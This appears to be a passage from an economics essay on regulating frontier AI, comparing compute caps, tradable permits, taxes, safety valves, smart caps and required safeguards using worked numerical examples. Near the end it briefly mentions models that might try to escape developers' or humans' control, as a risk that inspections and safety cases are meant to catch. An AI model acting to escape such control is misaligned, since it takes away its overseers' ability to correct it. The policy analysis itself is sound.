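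The suit wouldn't put a price on the risk. Bonta is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and he wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, but they would be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations, but that amount wouldn't depend on the harm the company risked. The court orders he seeks could matter more, but they would work like safety rules for a single company.

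Other cases come closer to charging for harm. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to its chatbot's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that includes claims of negligence and strict liability and names OpenAI's chief executive personally.

Legislators have moved more slowly. Mondaq's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* mentions a Senate bill that would apply product-liability standards to AI tools. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their safety precautions, which could help a plaintiff show that a company ignored its own rules. A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein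 in runaway AI* (2026).

Axios also quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro argues that the law should treat advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity, which would subject it to strict liability. But American courts are reluctant to put common activities in that category, so Ramakrishnan expects the argument to become harder to win as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

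## How would a cap work, and who would profit from it?

Under a cap on compute, developers would need permits for their largest training runs, and the regulator would issue only a limited number. The profit would go to whoever first holds the permits, which would be the public if the government auctions them and mostly the companies that already lead if it gives them away.

### Risk-weighted permits

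Christoph's February 2026 design covers only high-stakes training runs, which the regulator would identify by their compute and related signs of capability. Few companies would need permits. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which also bases its rules on compute, only a few companies are likely to be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That keeps the burden on the industry small but makes the permit market thin. Five developers doing two runs each would make about ten permit purchases a year, hardly enough to establish a reliable price.

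The regulator then caps the total compute that all these runs may use in a given period. Christoph gives no figure for the cap, and Europe's experience with carbon suggests that regulators can easily get it wrong. The EU issued too many permits at first, and their price crashed. In the model, any cap of 10 or more would also crash the price, because developers want only 10 units. The EU later tightened its cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. An AI regulator would have to keep tightening its cap just to offset better algorithms.

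The number of permits a run needs would depend on a risk multiplier, which independent evaluators would help set. At a permit price of 8, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 pays 4 per unit of compute, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 pays 12. Safety work that lowers the multiplier therefore saves a developer money, and saves more on a larger run. A flat compute tax has no such effect, because careful and careless developers pay the same rate.

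The multiplier also loosens the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, six permits would cover 12 units, more than developers would use with no rule. That is too many even if the evaluators are right. With d = 1, halving the damage from every unit raises the best amount only from 6 to 7.6, so the regulator would have to cut the number of permits from 6 to 3.8. If the evaluators are wrong, the cap is loose and the danger hasn't fallen. Christoph compares the multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and accepts that those rules raise the same problems of measurement and gaming.

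### A cap with a different aim

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose capping the power that companies use to run models for customers, to save energy and help academics and small companies compete. They would leave training uncapped because they fear that a cap on it would damage research. For catastrophic risk, this caps the wrong activity, because companies could use the freed chips for training, as they could under a token tax.

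The permits would be free. A company's allowance would equal the amount of computing it does, multiplied by a benchmark for the power each operation should need and by an adjustment factor that is normally 1. A company that uses less power per operation than the benchmark would have permits left over to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under a scheme like this. In their proof, an operation costs a to run and a permit for it costs b, while k describes how quickly results improve with more computing. The amount a company chooses falls from

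(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With all three numbers set at 1, that is a fall from 1 to 0.71. The number of permits appears in neither expression. The whole reduction comes from the price b, and a tax of b would produce the same reduction. The proof also assumes that each company's allowance is fixed, but under the proposed formula a company that does more computing receives more permits. For a company at the benchmark, the extra permits would eventually cover all the extra power. The scheme would then reward efficiency without limiting the total, so a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe can't hand out permits this way.

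### Catching a breach

Christoph would rely on random audits and escalating penalties, and wants obeying the rule to be cheaper than breaking it. This requires the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught to exceed the price of a permit. If audits catch one breach in ten and a permit costs 8, the fine has to be above 80 per unit. If a boom pushes the permit price to 12, the fine has to be above 120, so a fine set in normal times may be too small when AI becomes more valuable.

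At realistic sums, fines soon reach the limit of what a company owns. A developer that dodged $10 billion worth of permits would have to face a fine of $100 billion, which is everything the judgment-proof developer in the liability example had. Bornstein and Bedi mention one remedy, a deposit that a developer pays in advance and gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems. A similar deposit would give the government money to take if the developer breached the cap. Another weakness of penalties that escalate with each offence is that the first offence may be the dangerous run.

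It would be better to stop an unpermitted run before it starts. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have their own legal duties. A cloud company could then refuse a very large job from a customer without permits, although this wouldn't help with developers that own their data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests auditing developers before a run begins and making access to the newest chips depend on taking part. Because those chips are scarce, a developer would have a lot to lose by staying out.

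Developers might also split a run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, and Christoph expects some to try. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses to develop the final system, including compute it used for other models whose outputs contributed to that system. This would close the loophole in principle, but inspectors would need records for the whole project, and Christoph worries that governments could use such monitoring to watch private research.

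*A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that a limit can be cheaper to enforce than a tax. Anyone can see whether a shop is open on a day when all shops must close, but not whether it has paid its taxes. A total ban on large training runs has this advantage, because any large run an inspector finds is illegal. Tradable permits lose most of this advantage, because the inspector also has to check how many permits the cluster's owner holds, what its multiplier is and whether it has already used those permits for another run.

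However, Juan-Pablo Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, found that imperfect enforcement makes a quantity instrument better relative to a tax when costs and benefits are uncertain. Suppose the expected fine is 10 per unit. When θ is +4, a strict cap would push the permit price to 12, so some developers cheat instead, and activity rises from 6 to 7. In the gentle case (d = 1), that is closer to the best amount of 7.33. In the steep case (d = 6), the best amount is 6.5, so 7 is as far above it as 6 is below. For AI, even the gentle-case result is too optimistic, because a developer that cheats on its permits will probably hide the run from the safety evaluators too.

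### Should developers be able to trade permits?

Suppose two equal developers share the cap of 6, with three permits each. One has good news and would gain 12 from its last unit, while the other has bad news and would gain 4. If the second sells one permit to the first, each developer's last unit is then worth 8. The trade adds 4 in value, and total activity stays at 6.

If the harm depends only on the industry's total activity, trading permits doesn't hurt outsiders. Roberton Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, added tradable permits to Weitzman's comparison of taxes and fixed quotas. The choice between fixed and tradable quotas depends on how well a unit at one company can substitute for a unit at another. Suppose that marginal damage at each company also rises by c with each unit it does. Moving one permit from one developer to the other adds c to the total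 harm. The trade is worth 4 to the developers, so fixed quotas are better if c is above 4. The private value of an additional unit also falls by 4 with each unit a developer does, so Weitzman's comparison of slopes applies within the industry as well as to the industry as a whole.

There is good reason to think c is large for frontier training. If the main danger comes from the most capable single model, six companies with permits for 10²⁶ operations each are much safer than one company with permits for 6 × 10²⁶. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would avoid the problem by banning any system above a compute threshold, which leaves no permits to trade.

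The savings from trade are also likely to be small, because developers trade only when their surprises differ. If the correlation between the two developers' surprises is 0.8, they get opposite surprises one time in ten, and the average gain from trade is only 0.4. The case for trading is strongest in industries with many dissimilar firms, which frontier AI doesn't have.

Some concentration might still be welcome. Fewer sites are easier to inspect, and a developer with a secure lead has less reason to rush. Risk multipliers would also shift permits towards careful developers. In the two-developer example without surprises, multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 would let the careful developer expand from three units to 4.2 and cut the other to 2.6. But Bornstein and Bedi ask what would happen if the aims of a few very powerful companies diverged from the public's.

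A sensible compromise would let developers trade permits but limit the size of any single training run. With about ten sales a year, the regulator could also review each one and refuse any that would let one developer corner the permit market.

Permits should probably expire too. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save them for later years, as carbon markets do, but a developer that saved three years' permits could then carry out one run three times the usual size. Better algorithms would also let it do more with each saved permit. The economic case for saving permits is also weaker than it looks. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2018) modeled firms that learn their future costs two periods before the regulator does. Even then, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always did better than letting firms save and borrow permits.

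### Who gets the 48?

At a permit price of 8, the six permits in the model are worth 48. The government collects this money if it auctions the permits, and developers keep it otherwise. Economists call it a scarcity rent because it comes from the limited supply of permits. Depending on the surprise θ, an auction raises 72 or 24 and a tax raises 64 or 32, but both average 48.

Developers have the same incentive to limit their compute use whether they buy permits or get them free. A developer that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it for 8, so each unit costs it 8 either way. The choice between an auction and free permits affects who ends up richer.

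Whether developers profit from the cap depends on how much of AI's value reaches their customers. So far the model has assumed that developers keep all of it. If they compete so hard that customers pay only what the service costs to provide, customers get the whole value instead, and a cap raises the price they pay by 8. Here is what each group gains or loses compared with no rule at all, leaving out the 40 in prevented damage:

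| Who gets AI's value | How permits are issued | Developers | Customers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Free | −16 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers | Auctioned | −64 | 0 | +48 |
| Customers | Free | +48 | −64 | 0 |
| Customers | Auctioned | 0 | −64 | +48 |

Each row adds up to −16, the cost of the cap. In the third row, developers gain 48 from a rule meant to restrain them. A perfect cartel would cut activity to 5, charge customers 10 above cost and make 50. A cap of 6 with free permits therefore gives competing developers 96% of a cartel's profit, and the government enforces the limit for them.

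### Windfall profits in Europe

The third row of the table resembles what happened in the EU's carbon market. Power companies got most of their permits free in the early years but charged customers as if they had paid for them. Öko-Institut's *Free allocation of emission allowances and CDM/JI credits within the EU ETS* puts the additional revenue of electricity producers over the first two trading periods at about €39 billion, or €34.8 billion after subtracting a German tax on nuclear fuel. Free permits account for much of this but not all, because nuclear plants, which need no carbon permits, also sell their electricity at the higher price. Auctioning permits wouldn't remove that kind of gain, in electricity or in AI. An AI developer that needs few permits because its algorithms are efficient would still benefit when its rivals' costs pushed prices up.

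Heavy industry profited as well. CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS*, a study for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, covers 15 industries in 19 countries. It estimates their additional profits between 2008 and 2019 at €30 billion to over €50 billion, with iron and steel gaining the most. Bruegel's *Europe’s emissions trading system* gives a range of €26 billion to €46 billion. CE Delft (2021) attributes the largest part of the profits to charging customers for permits that companies had received for free, about €4 billion to permits that companies didn't need, and €3 billion to cheap foreign credits.

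Carbon Market Watch's *Era of European industry free lunches needs to stop* (2026) cites research on the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, which had the most market power in its industry from 2005 to 2018. The company made large profits from surplus permits while emitting the most carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. A government that gave out compute permits based on past use would likewise reward the firms that had trained the most, even if they had done so carelessly.

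Free permits are also hard to withdraw. Auctions became the norm for power companies after 2012, but the European Commission reports that free permits still covered nearly half the emissions from fixed installations in 2024. In industries protected by a new border charge on imports, free permits will shrink by only 2.5% in 2026 and 5% in 2027. The EU gave these permits to stop factories from moving abroad, and Bornstein and Bedi likewise want free permits to prevent what they call "AI leakage". Free permits do little to keep a developer at home unless the developer would lose them by leaving.

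AI developers might pass on less of the permit price to customers than European power companies did, because a customer who finds a chatbot too expensive can often switch to a foreign or older model, while a household can't easily buy electricity from another continent. This would shrink the developers' windfall from free permits without giving the public any share of it.

### Lobbying for the money

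Many economists have argued that taxes are less open to corruption than permits, because a permit scheme creates valuable assets for politicians to hand out. MacKenzie, in *Prices versus quantities with distributional rent seeking*, replies that people also compete for the revenue from a tax. Usually only the regulated companies compete for free permits, whereas anybody can lobby for a share of public money.

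In MacKenzie's model, each group's share of the prize equals its share of all the money spent on lobbying. If n equal groups compete, together they spend

(n − 1)/n

of what the prize is worth. Five developers competing for permits worth 48 would spend 38.4, or 80% of it. A thousand groups competing for tax or auction revenue would spend nearly all of what was available. But laws often reserve revenue for particular purposes, and some of it disappears in administration. If only half of the 48 is open to competition, lobbying for it costs about 24. With five developers, free permits waste more on lobbying whenever less than about 80% of the revenue is up for grabs. MacKenzie adds that politicians who benefit from lobbying may prefer free permits for this very reason, which might explain why governments choose them so often.

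Christoph would spend the auction money on auditors and safety evaluations in countries that lack them, but governments don't always spend such revenue as promised. New York, for example, moved auction revenue from the north-eastern US carbon market out of energy efficiency and put it toward the state's budget deficit.

Taxes also invite lobbying for exemptions. At a tax of 8, each exempt unit is worth 8 to its owner, and almost every user of compute can point to a worthy purpose. A cap can be better protected against such lobbying. When companies lobbied for extra permits under the American acid rain programme, a "ratchet" in the law reduced everybody's permits in proportion to keep the total the same. Any extra permits for one company therefore came partly from its rivals, who had good reason to object. A tax exemption doesn't hurt rivals as directly, and it increases total activity.

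### The dispute over capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Fixed costs are one way it could happen. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue can easily pay, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue will close.

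Sacks had been more specific in October, in a post about a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the threshold, since Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models to be above it by the end of 2028.

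A law could meet this objection with a better threshold, applying only to the companies that spend most on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Under a cap, however, exempting small firms isn't enough, because a start-up that grew past the threshold would need permits. If the government had given them all to the incumbents, the start-up would have to buy them from its rivals. In an auction it could bid on the same terms as everybody else, though still against much richer companies.

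Keeping new developers away from the frontier might make AI safer, since each additional competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The same cap can therefore protect both the public and the incumbents' profits. A rule isn't necessarily bad because companies would gain from it, but that gain is why the government should take the 48 for itself.

Sacks's alternatives are weak on catastrophic risk. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked in September why AI companies need the government's approval to slow down. A company can slow down by itself, but the danger from its rivals remains. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, but no developer could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

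People who want stricter rules have similar suspicions about the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

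The details of a proposal give some evidence of a company's motives, which are hard to judge from outside. A company seeking the rent would ask for free permits in proportion to its past compute, and for a threshold low enough to burden smaller rivals. It would have little reason to ask for an auction, which in the model costs developers 48 more than free permits do. Amodei's plan relies on testing and waiting periods, not permits, so any advantage for Anthropic would have to come from compliance costs or from slowing its competitors. The 10²⁵ threshold in the October bill is more suspicious and easier to fix.

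## Can a cap and a tax be combined?

A regulator can combine a cap with a tax, and the best combination is never worse than the better of the two alone. The usual design is a cap with a safety valve, a price at which the regulator sells as many extra permits as developers want. The permit price can't rise above that level, because no developer would pay a rival more than the regulator charges. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, suggested mixing the two instruments two years after Weitzman's paper.

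Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains why the best mix can't do worse than a cap or a tax alone. If the valve price is so high that nobody ever pays it, the rule is an ordinary cap. If the regulator issues no permits, developers have to buy every unit at the valve price, and the rule is an ordinary tax. A regulator that can choose any valve price and any number of permits can therefore still choose a plain cap or a plain tax. But this is true only of the best mix, and a badly chosen valve price can make a good cap worse.

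### A valve at 9

Suppose the regulator adds a safety valve at 9 to the cap of 6. When θ is +4, the permit price under the plain cap is 12. With the valve, developers buy extra permits until another unit is worth only 9 to them:

12 − 2(E − 6) = 9, so E = 7.5.

If damage is gentle (d = 1), the best amount is 7.33, and the valve cuts the loss from 2.67 to 0.04. If damage is steep (d = 6), the best amount is 6.5. Developers overshoot it by 1 with the valve but fall short by 0.5 under the plain cap, so the valve raises the loss from 1 to 4.

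In the steep case, a valve price of 9 is too low. Marginal damage at the best amount, 6.5, is 11, so a valve price of 11 would lead developers to choose exactly that amount. Any valve price between 10 and 12 would improve on the plain cap in the steep case, as would any price from 8 to 12 in the gentle case. A regulator that doesn't know how steep the damage is should therefore set the valve price high.

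Even a high price gives little protection against a very large surprise, because the regulator has promised to sell unlimited permits at that price. If a breakthrough added 20 to the value of every unit, a valve at 11 would let activity reach 14.5. That would be tolerable with gentle damage, since the best amount would be 12.7. With steep damage, the best amount would be 8.5, and the loss would be 144, compared with 25 under the plain cap.

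### Floors and collars

A price floor works the other way. The regulator refuses to sell permits below a minimum price, or buys them back when the price falls that low. When θ is −4, the permit price under the plain cap is 4. A floor of 5 would cut activity from 6 to 5.5, which is closer to the best amount in both cases. A price collar is a cap with both a floor and a valve. Here are the expected losses, averaged over the two values of θ:

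| Rule | Gentle damage (d = 1) | Steep damage (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of 8 | 0.67 | 9 |
| Cap of 6 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Cap of 6, valve at 9 | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Cap of 6, floor of 5 | 1.85 | 0.5 |
| Cap of 6, collar from 7 to 9 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Cap of 6, collar from 5 to 11 | 1.04 | 0 |

The last collar is perfect in the steep case only because θ has two possible values. With more values, some loss would remain. The narrow collar behaves much like a tax and the wide one much like a cap, so the choice of collar still depends on how steep the damage is.

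Under a full collar, the regulator commits to buying and selling permits to keep their price within a set range (Karp and Traeger 2025, *Smart Cap*). California's carbon market has a partial version.

The European Union chose a different remedy for the surplus of permits and low prices that followed the 2008 recession: a market stability reserve, which withdraws permits when too many are unused and cancels some of them. The reserve responds to the number of unused permits rather than their price. Karp and Traeger complain that its rules are complicated and that their effect on the price is hard to forecast, which is a serious fault in a rule meant to guide investment.

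A valve is most useful when the cap is far too strict. In Pizer's simulations of climate policy, the best tax gains $337 billion, the best cap gains only $69 billion, and the best hybrid does barely better than the tax. But a cap that holds emissions at their 1990 level from 2010 onwards loses about $3.4 trillion. Adding a valve at $20 per tonne of carbon turns that loss into a gain of $272 billion, while a valve at $100 only reduces the loss to $287 billion.

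An AI regulator could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose it sets the cap at 3 instead of 6, damage is steep and θ turns out to be zero. The loss is then 36. A valve at 9, which did harm when the cap was set well, would let activity rise to 5.5 and cut the loss to 1.

### Which hybrids are safe near a catastrophe?

A floor without a valve is the safest of these hybrids, because a floor that is too high prevents valuable work but never adds danger. A tax combined with a hard limit has the same effect. With a tax of 5 and a limit of 6, developers do 5.5 units when θ is −4 and 6 when it is +4, the same as under a cap with a floor of 5. The tax may be easier to run if the government has given the permits away, because the government can charge for their use without buying any back.

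The regulator could also limit the valve's supply. If it offers only half a unit of extra permits, activity can't exceed 6.5 however valuable AI becomes. With steep damage, the loss after the breakthrough that adds 20 would be 16, less than under the plain cap and far less than with an unlimited valve.

The regulator could also open the valve only after a safety review. A high permit price is good evidence that AI has become more valuable, but it doesn't show whether AI has also become more dangerous. If value and danger rise by the same amount (λ = 1), the best amount stays at 6, and the valve at 9 causes a loss of 3.38 even with gentle damage. Suppose danger rises this way in half of all upward surprises and stays unchanged in the other half. The average loss in a boom is then 1.71 with an automatic valve and 1.33 with the plain cap. If reviewers could always tell the two kinds of surprise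 apart, the loss would be 0.02.

In this example, the reviewers would have to be right only about 56% of the time to do better than the plain cap, but errors do far more harm when damage rises steeply. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that many reviews will be inconclusive, and the regulator should keep the valve shut after an inconclusive review.

A hard limit may also protect people less than it seems to. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) simulates a world in which damage rises sharply once warming passes three degrees. He assumes that the regulator knows the threshold, because uncertainty about it would smooth out the damage curve. The best cap never improves on the expected welfare under the best tax by more than 10%, even though these conditions should be ideal for a cap.

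One reason is that governments limit emissions, while the threshold is a temperature, and the link between the two is uncertain. To be confident of staying below three degrees, they have to set a cap that is usually stricter than necessary. The link between compute and dangerous capability is at least as uncertain. The other reason is that avoiding the catastrophe is worth so much that either instrument brings a huge gain, which suggests that having a strict rule matters more than choosing the ideal kind. Still, ten per cent of such a gain can be hundreds of billions of dollars.

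### A charge that rises with activity

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that taxes do worse than caps only because Weitzman restricted taxes to a single rate. They would let the rate rise with activity so that it always equals marginal damage. In the steep case, the rate would be 5 at E = 5.5, 8 at E = 6 and 11 at E = 6.5. Developers would then choose the best amounts, 6.5 when θ is +4 and 5.5 when it is −4.

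The schedule that Weitzman thought impractical had a different rate for each value of θ, which the regulator can't see. In Kaplow and Shavell's schedule, the rate depends on the amount of activity, which the regulator can measure. To set this schedule, the regulator needs to know the damage curve, but it doesn't need to know what AI is worth to developers, as it would to set a cap or a single tax rate.

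The regulator needs only an estimate of the damage curve to set the tax schedule. Suppose it thinks that d is equally likely to be 1 or 6. It should charge the average of the two schedules, which rises by 3.5 per unit. Its expected loss is then 0.38, compared with 1.83 under the cap and 4.83 under the fixed tax. A cap is a crude schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate above it. A regulator that thinks damage rises sharply past some point can therefore make the tax rate rise sharply there too.

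This argument is convincing for a single company. With several companies, the right rate for each depends on what the others do, and the companies learn the total only afterwards. Kaplow and Shavell reply that companies would soon learn to predict the rate, just as they predict next week's prices for their materials. But a frontier developer that starts one or two large runs a year would get very little practice at predicting it.

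Kaplow and Shavell, like Weitzman, mostly assume that damage and cost are unrelated. If λ is positive instead, the schedule has to be steeper than marginal damage. Karp gives its slope as

b(W + λ)/(1 − λ).

With gentle damage, the schedule's slope is 1 when λ is 0 and about 2.3 when λ is 0.3. When λ reaches 1, the schedule is vertical, so it is an ordinary cap.

Karp calls such a schedule a smart tax and considers it practical for a few firms but not for many. In a large industry, nobody knows the total in time to work out the rate. Under any of these rules, each firm in a small industry has to predict what the others will do, so a smart tax is no more demanding for it than a plain tax or quota.

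Large firms do complicate the rate. When a big developer does one more unit, it raises the rate on all its other units as well, so it holds back too much. With gentle damage and θ at zero, five equal developers facing a rate of 2 + E would stop at a total of 5.6 instead of 6. Karp's formula corrects for this, but in his model the firms suffer all the damage themselves. For five developers that bear none of it, the same reasoning gives a rate of

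2 + (5/6)E,

which brings the total back to 6.

### Certificates that stretch and shrink

Karp and Traeger's smart cap gets the same result from a permit market. The regulator issues a fixed number of certificates and announces in advance how much activity each one will allow at each market price. Let p be the price of a certificate and q the number of units it allows, so that one unit costs p/q. With six certificates, total activity is 6q. The regulator chooses q so that the cost of a unit equals marginal damage at that total. With gentle damage this means

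p/q = 2 + 6q, or p = 2q + 6q².

The market then settles as follows:

| Damage | θ | Certificate price | Units per certificate | Cost of a unit | Total E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | +4 | 11.41 | 1.22 | 9.33 | 7.33 |
| Gentle | −4 | 5.19 | 0.78 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| Steep | +4 | 11.92 | 1.08 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Steep | −4 | 4.58 | 0.92 | 5 | 5.5 |

Each total is the best amount. Developers only have to watch the certificate price, and the regulator never has to buy or sell permits to keep the price above a floor or below a ceiling.

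A smart cap can also tighten in a boom, which no fixed tax or safety valve can do. If danger rises twice as fast as value (λ = 2), the best amount with gentle damage falls to 4.67 when θ is +4. The regulator would announce that each certificate allows less as its price rises, and at θ = +4 each would allow 0.78 units.

Another advantage of the smart cap is that voluntary restraint lowers the total. If a cautious developer gives up one unit under an ordinary cap, its rivals buy the spare permit and the total doesn't change. Under the smart cap, the lower certificate price reduces everyone's allowance, and the total falls by 0.67 units with gentle damage or 0.25 units with steep damage. Under a fixed tax, it would fall by the whole unit.

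However, big buyers can distort the market. Karp and Traeger consider the extreme case of a single buyer, which could reduce its demand to lower the certificate price. If each certificate permits more activity as the price rises, the buyer would do less than the best amount, which at least errs on the side of safety. It would do more than the best amount if the best total falls as the cost of a unit rises. This happens when a breakthrough adds more danger than value, so the distortion would be worst when restraint matters most. A regulator can redesign the certificates to offset this, but it must know how much market power the buyers have.

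### Could either work for compute?

To use a smart tax or a smart cap on compute, a regulator would need estimates of λ and of the expected damage at several levels of activity, and both estimates are still largely guesswork. It would also need a measure of compute that adjusts for better algorithms.

The smart cap also needs more trading than a few frontier developers would provide, because the certificate price determines how much everyone may do. The smart tax needs a prompt count of total activity. Karp and Traeger (2021), in an earlier version of *Smart Cap*, point out that a smart tax on carbon would require an agency to publish a running total of emissions in real time. Keeping such a total is much easier with a handful of AI developers. The fortnightly reports that Larsen and Dean propose could supply it for research compute, so the smart tax seems the better fit for frontier AI.

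Karp and Traeger designed the smart cap for carbon, and Karp writes about pollution. The closest proposal for AI is probably Christoph's, but in it the number of permits a run needs depends on the assessed risk, not the market price. Karp and Traeger also suggest a simpler version, in which the regulator sets each period's cap based on the previous period's permit price. That would be easier to explain to a legislature, but an AI breakthrough could cause harm before the cap adjusted.

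A rising charge also depends on an accurate estimate of the damage curve. If the regulator set the charge for a gentle curve when the true curve was steep, the breakthrough that adds 20 would take activity to 12.7 and cause a loss of 69, compared with 25 under the plain cap. The regulator would therefore be wise to add a hard limit above the schedule, high enough that developers rarely reach it.

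## When are required safeguards better than taxes or caps?

Required safeguards are better than a tax or a cap when making AI safer costs less than building less of it, and when an inspector can check the safeguards more easily than the risk. Safeguards change how carefully developers build AI, whereas a tax or a cap on compute changes how much they build. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) similarly separates safeguards from restrictions on the inputs to AI research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to evaluate risk as another factor. Required safeguards depend on that ability more than a cap does, because someone has to judge whether they work.

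### Less AI or safer AI?

Let total risk be the amount of AI multiplied by the risk per unit. For simplicity, suppose each unit does 8 of expected damage, however many units there are (d = 0). Without a rule, developers do ten units, and expected damage is 80. A regulator can halve that by cutting activity to five units, which costs developers 25. Or it can require a safeguard that halves the damage from each unit. If the safeguard costs 1 per unit, protecting all ten units costs 10, which is much less than the cut. If it costs 3 per unit, the total is 30, and the cut is cheaper. Halving activity again would cost developers another 31.25, more than the first cut, because they have already given up the units they valued least.

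The regulator doesn't have to aim for half, of course. With the best tax for this case, and letting developers adjust to the cost of the safeguard, the results are:

| Rule | E | Private value after paying for safeguards | Damage | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Tax of 8 | 6 | 84 | 48 | 36 |
| Safeguard costing 1 per unit | 9.5 | 90.25 | 38 | 52.25 |
| The same safeguard and a tax of 4 | 7.5 | 86.25 | 30 | 56.25 |
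| Safeguard costing 5 per unit | 7.5 | 56.25 | 30 | 26.25 |

Requiring the cheap safeguard is far better than the tax, although developers build almost as much as before, but requiring the expensive one is worse than the tax. The requirement and the tax are equally good when the safeguard costs about 3.35 per unit.

Gan makes a similar comparison for an AI lab that needs more compute for safety research. The lab can take it from customers, which leaves the pace of AI unchanged, or from capability research, which slows it. If customers give up services worth about two months of what they would normally receive during the dangerous period, taking all the extra compute from them lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with the lower estimate. The best rule Gan tested that also slows research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage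 point.

In this example, care achieves nearly everything if safety research works as well as Gan assumes. But once capability research takes more than about 64% of a lab's compute, slowing research becomes the cheaper way to reduce risk. Gan thinks the frontier lab mentioned earlier is past that point, based on its accounts. Gan also finds that safety work should come early, because knowledge gained early makes everything afterwards safer. A standard that starts only when models become dangerous would miss much of this benefit.

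### Methods, tests, licences and safety cases

Weitzman thought that prices might be "greatly disadvantaged from the start" where output is hard to measure but a pass-fail test is cheap. One reason is that a pass-fail test can tolerate bad measurement. Suppose a test estimates a model's chance of causing a disaster, but may be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A tax based on the estimate could be ten times too high or too low for any model. With a pass mark of 0.01%, the same test can give the wrong result only for models whose true risk is between 0.001% and 0.1%. This is a real advantage if most models are far from the pass mark, but a small one if developers build models that only just pass.

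Safety rules differ in what the inspector has to check:

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Required method | Use a particular safeguard, such as encrypting model weights | Whether the safeguard is in place |
| Performance standard | Reach a measured level of safety by any method | The result of a test |
| Licence | Get permission before training or release | Whether the developer meets the conditions |
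| Safety case | Give a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough | Whether the argument is convincing |

In Weitzman's mine, an inspector only has to check that the required safeguards are in place, and the same is true of some AI safeguards. An inspector can see whether a developer has encrypted its model's weights, but not whether the model would try to escape the developer's control. The easy tests mostly check for safeguards, and a developer could pass all of them with a dangerous model.

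The timing of a licence matters too. If it is required before training, the regulator has no model to test and must judge the developer's plans and earlier models. The regulator can test the model itself before release, but by then somebody may have stolen it, or it may have done damage from inside the company. A release licence can at least begin with a limited trial, as in the two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues.

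The United States came close to licensing AI in 2026 without passing a law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to new models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, making them unavailable to the public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is strongly critical of the administration. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government cleared a wider launch in July.

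The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but didn't publish it. A developer that doesn't know the conditions can't design a model to meet them, and a government that keeps them secret can easily favour one company over another. Licensing can avoid both problems if the rules are published, as they are for driving tests.

### The argument over safety cases

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a rule that requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must stop until it has dealt with their concerns.

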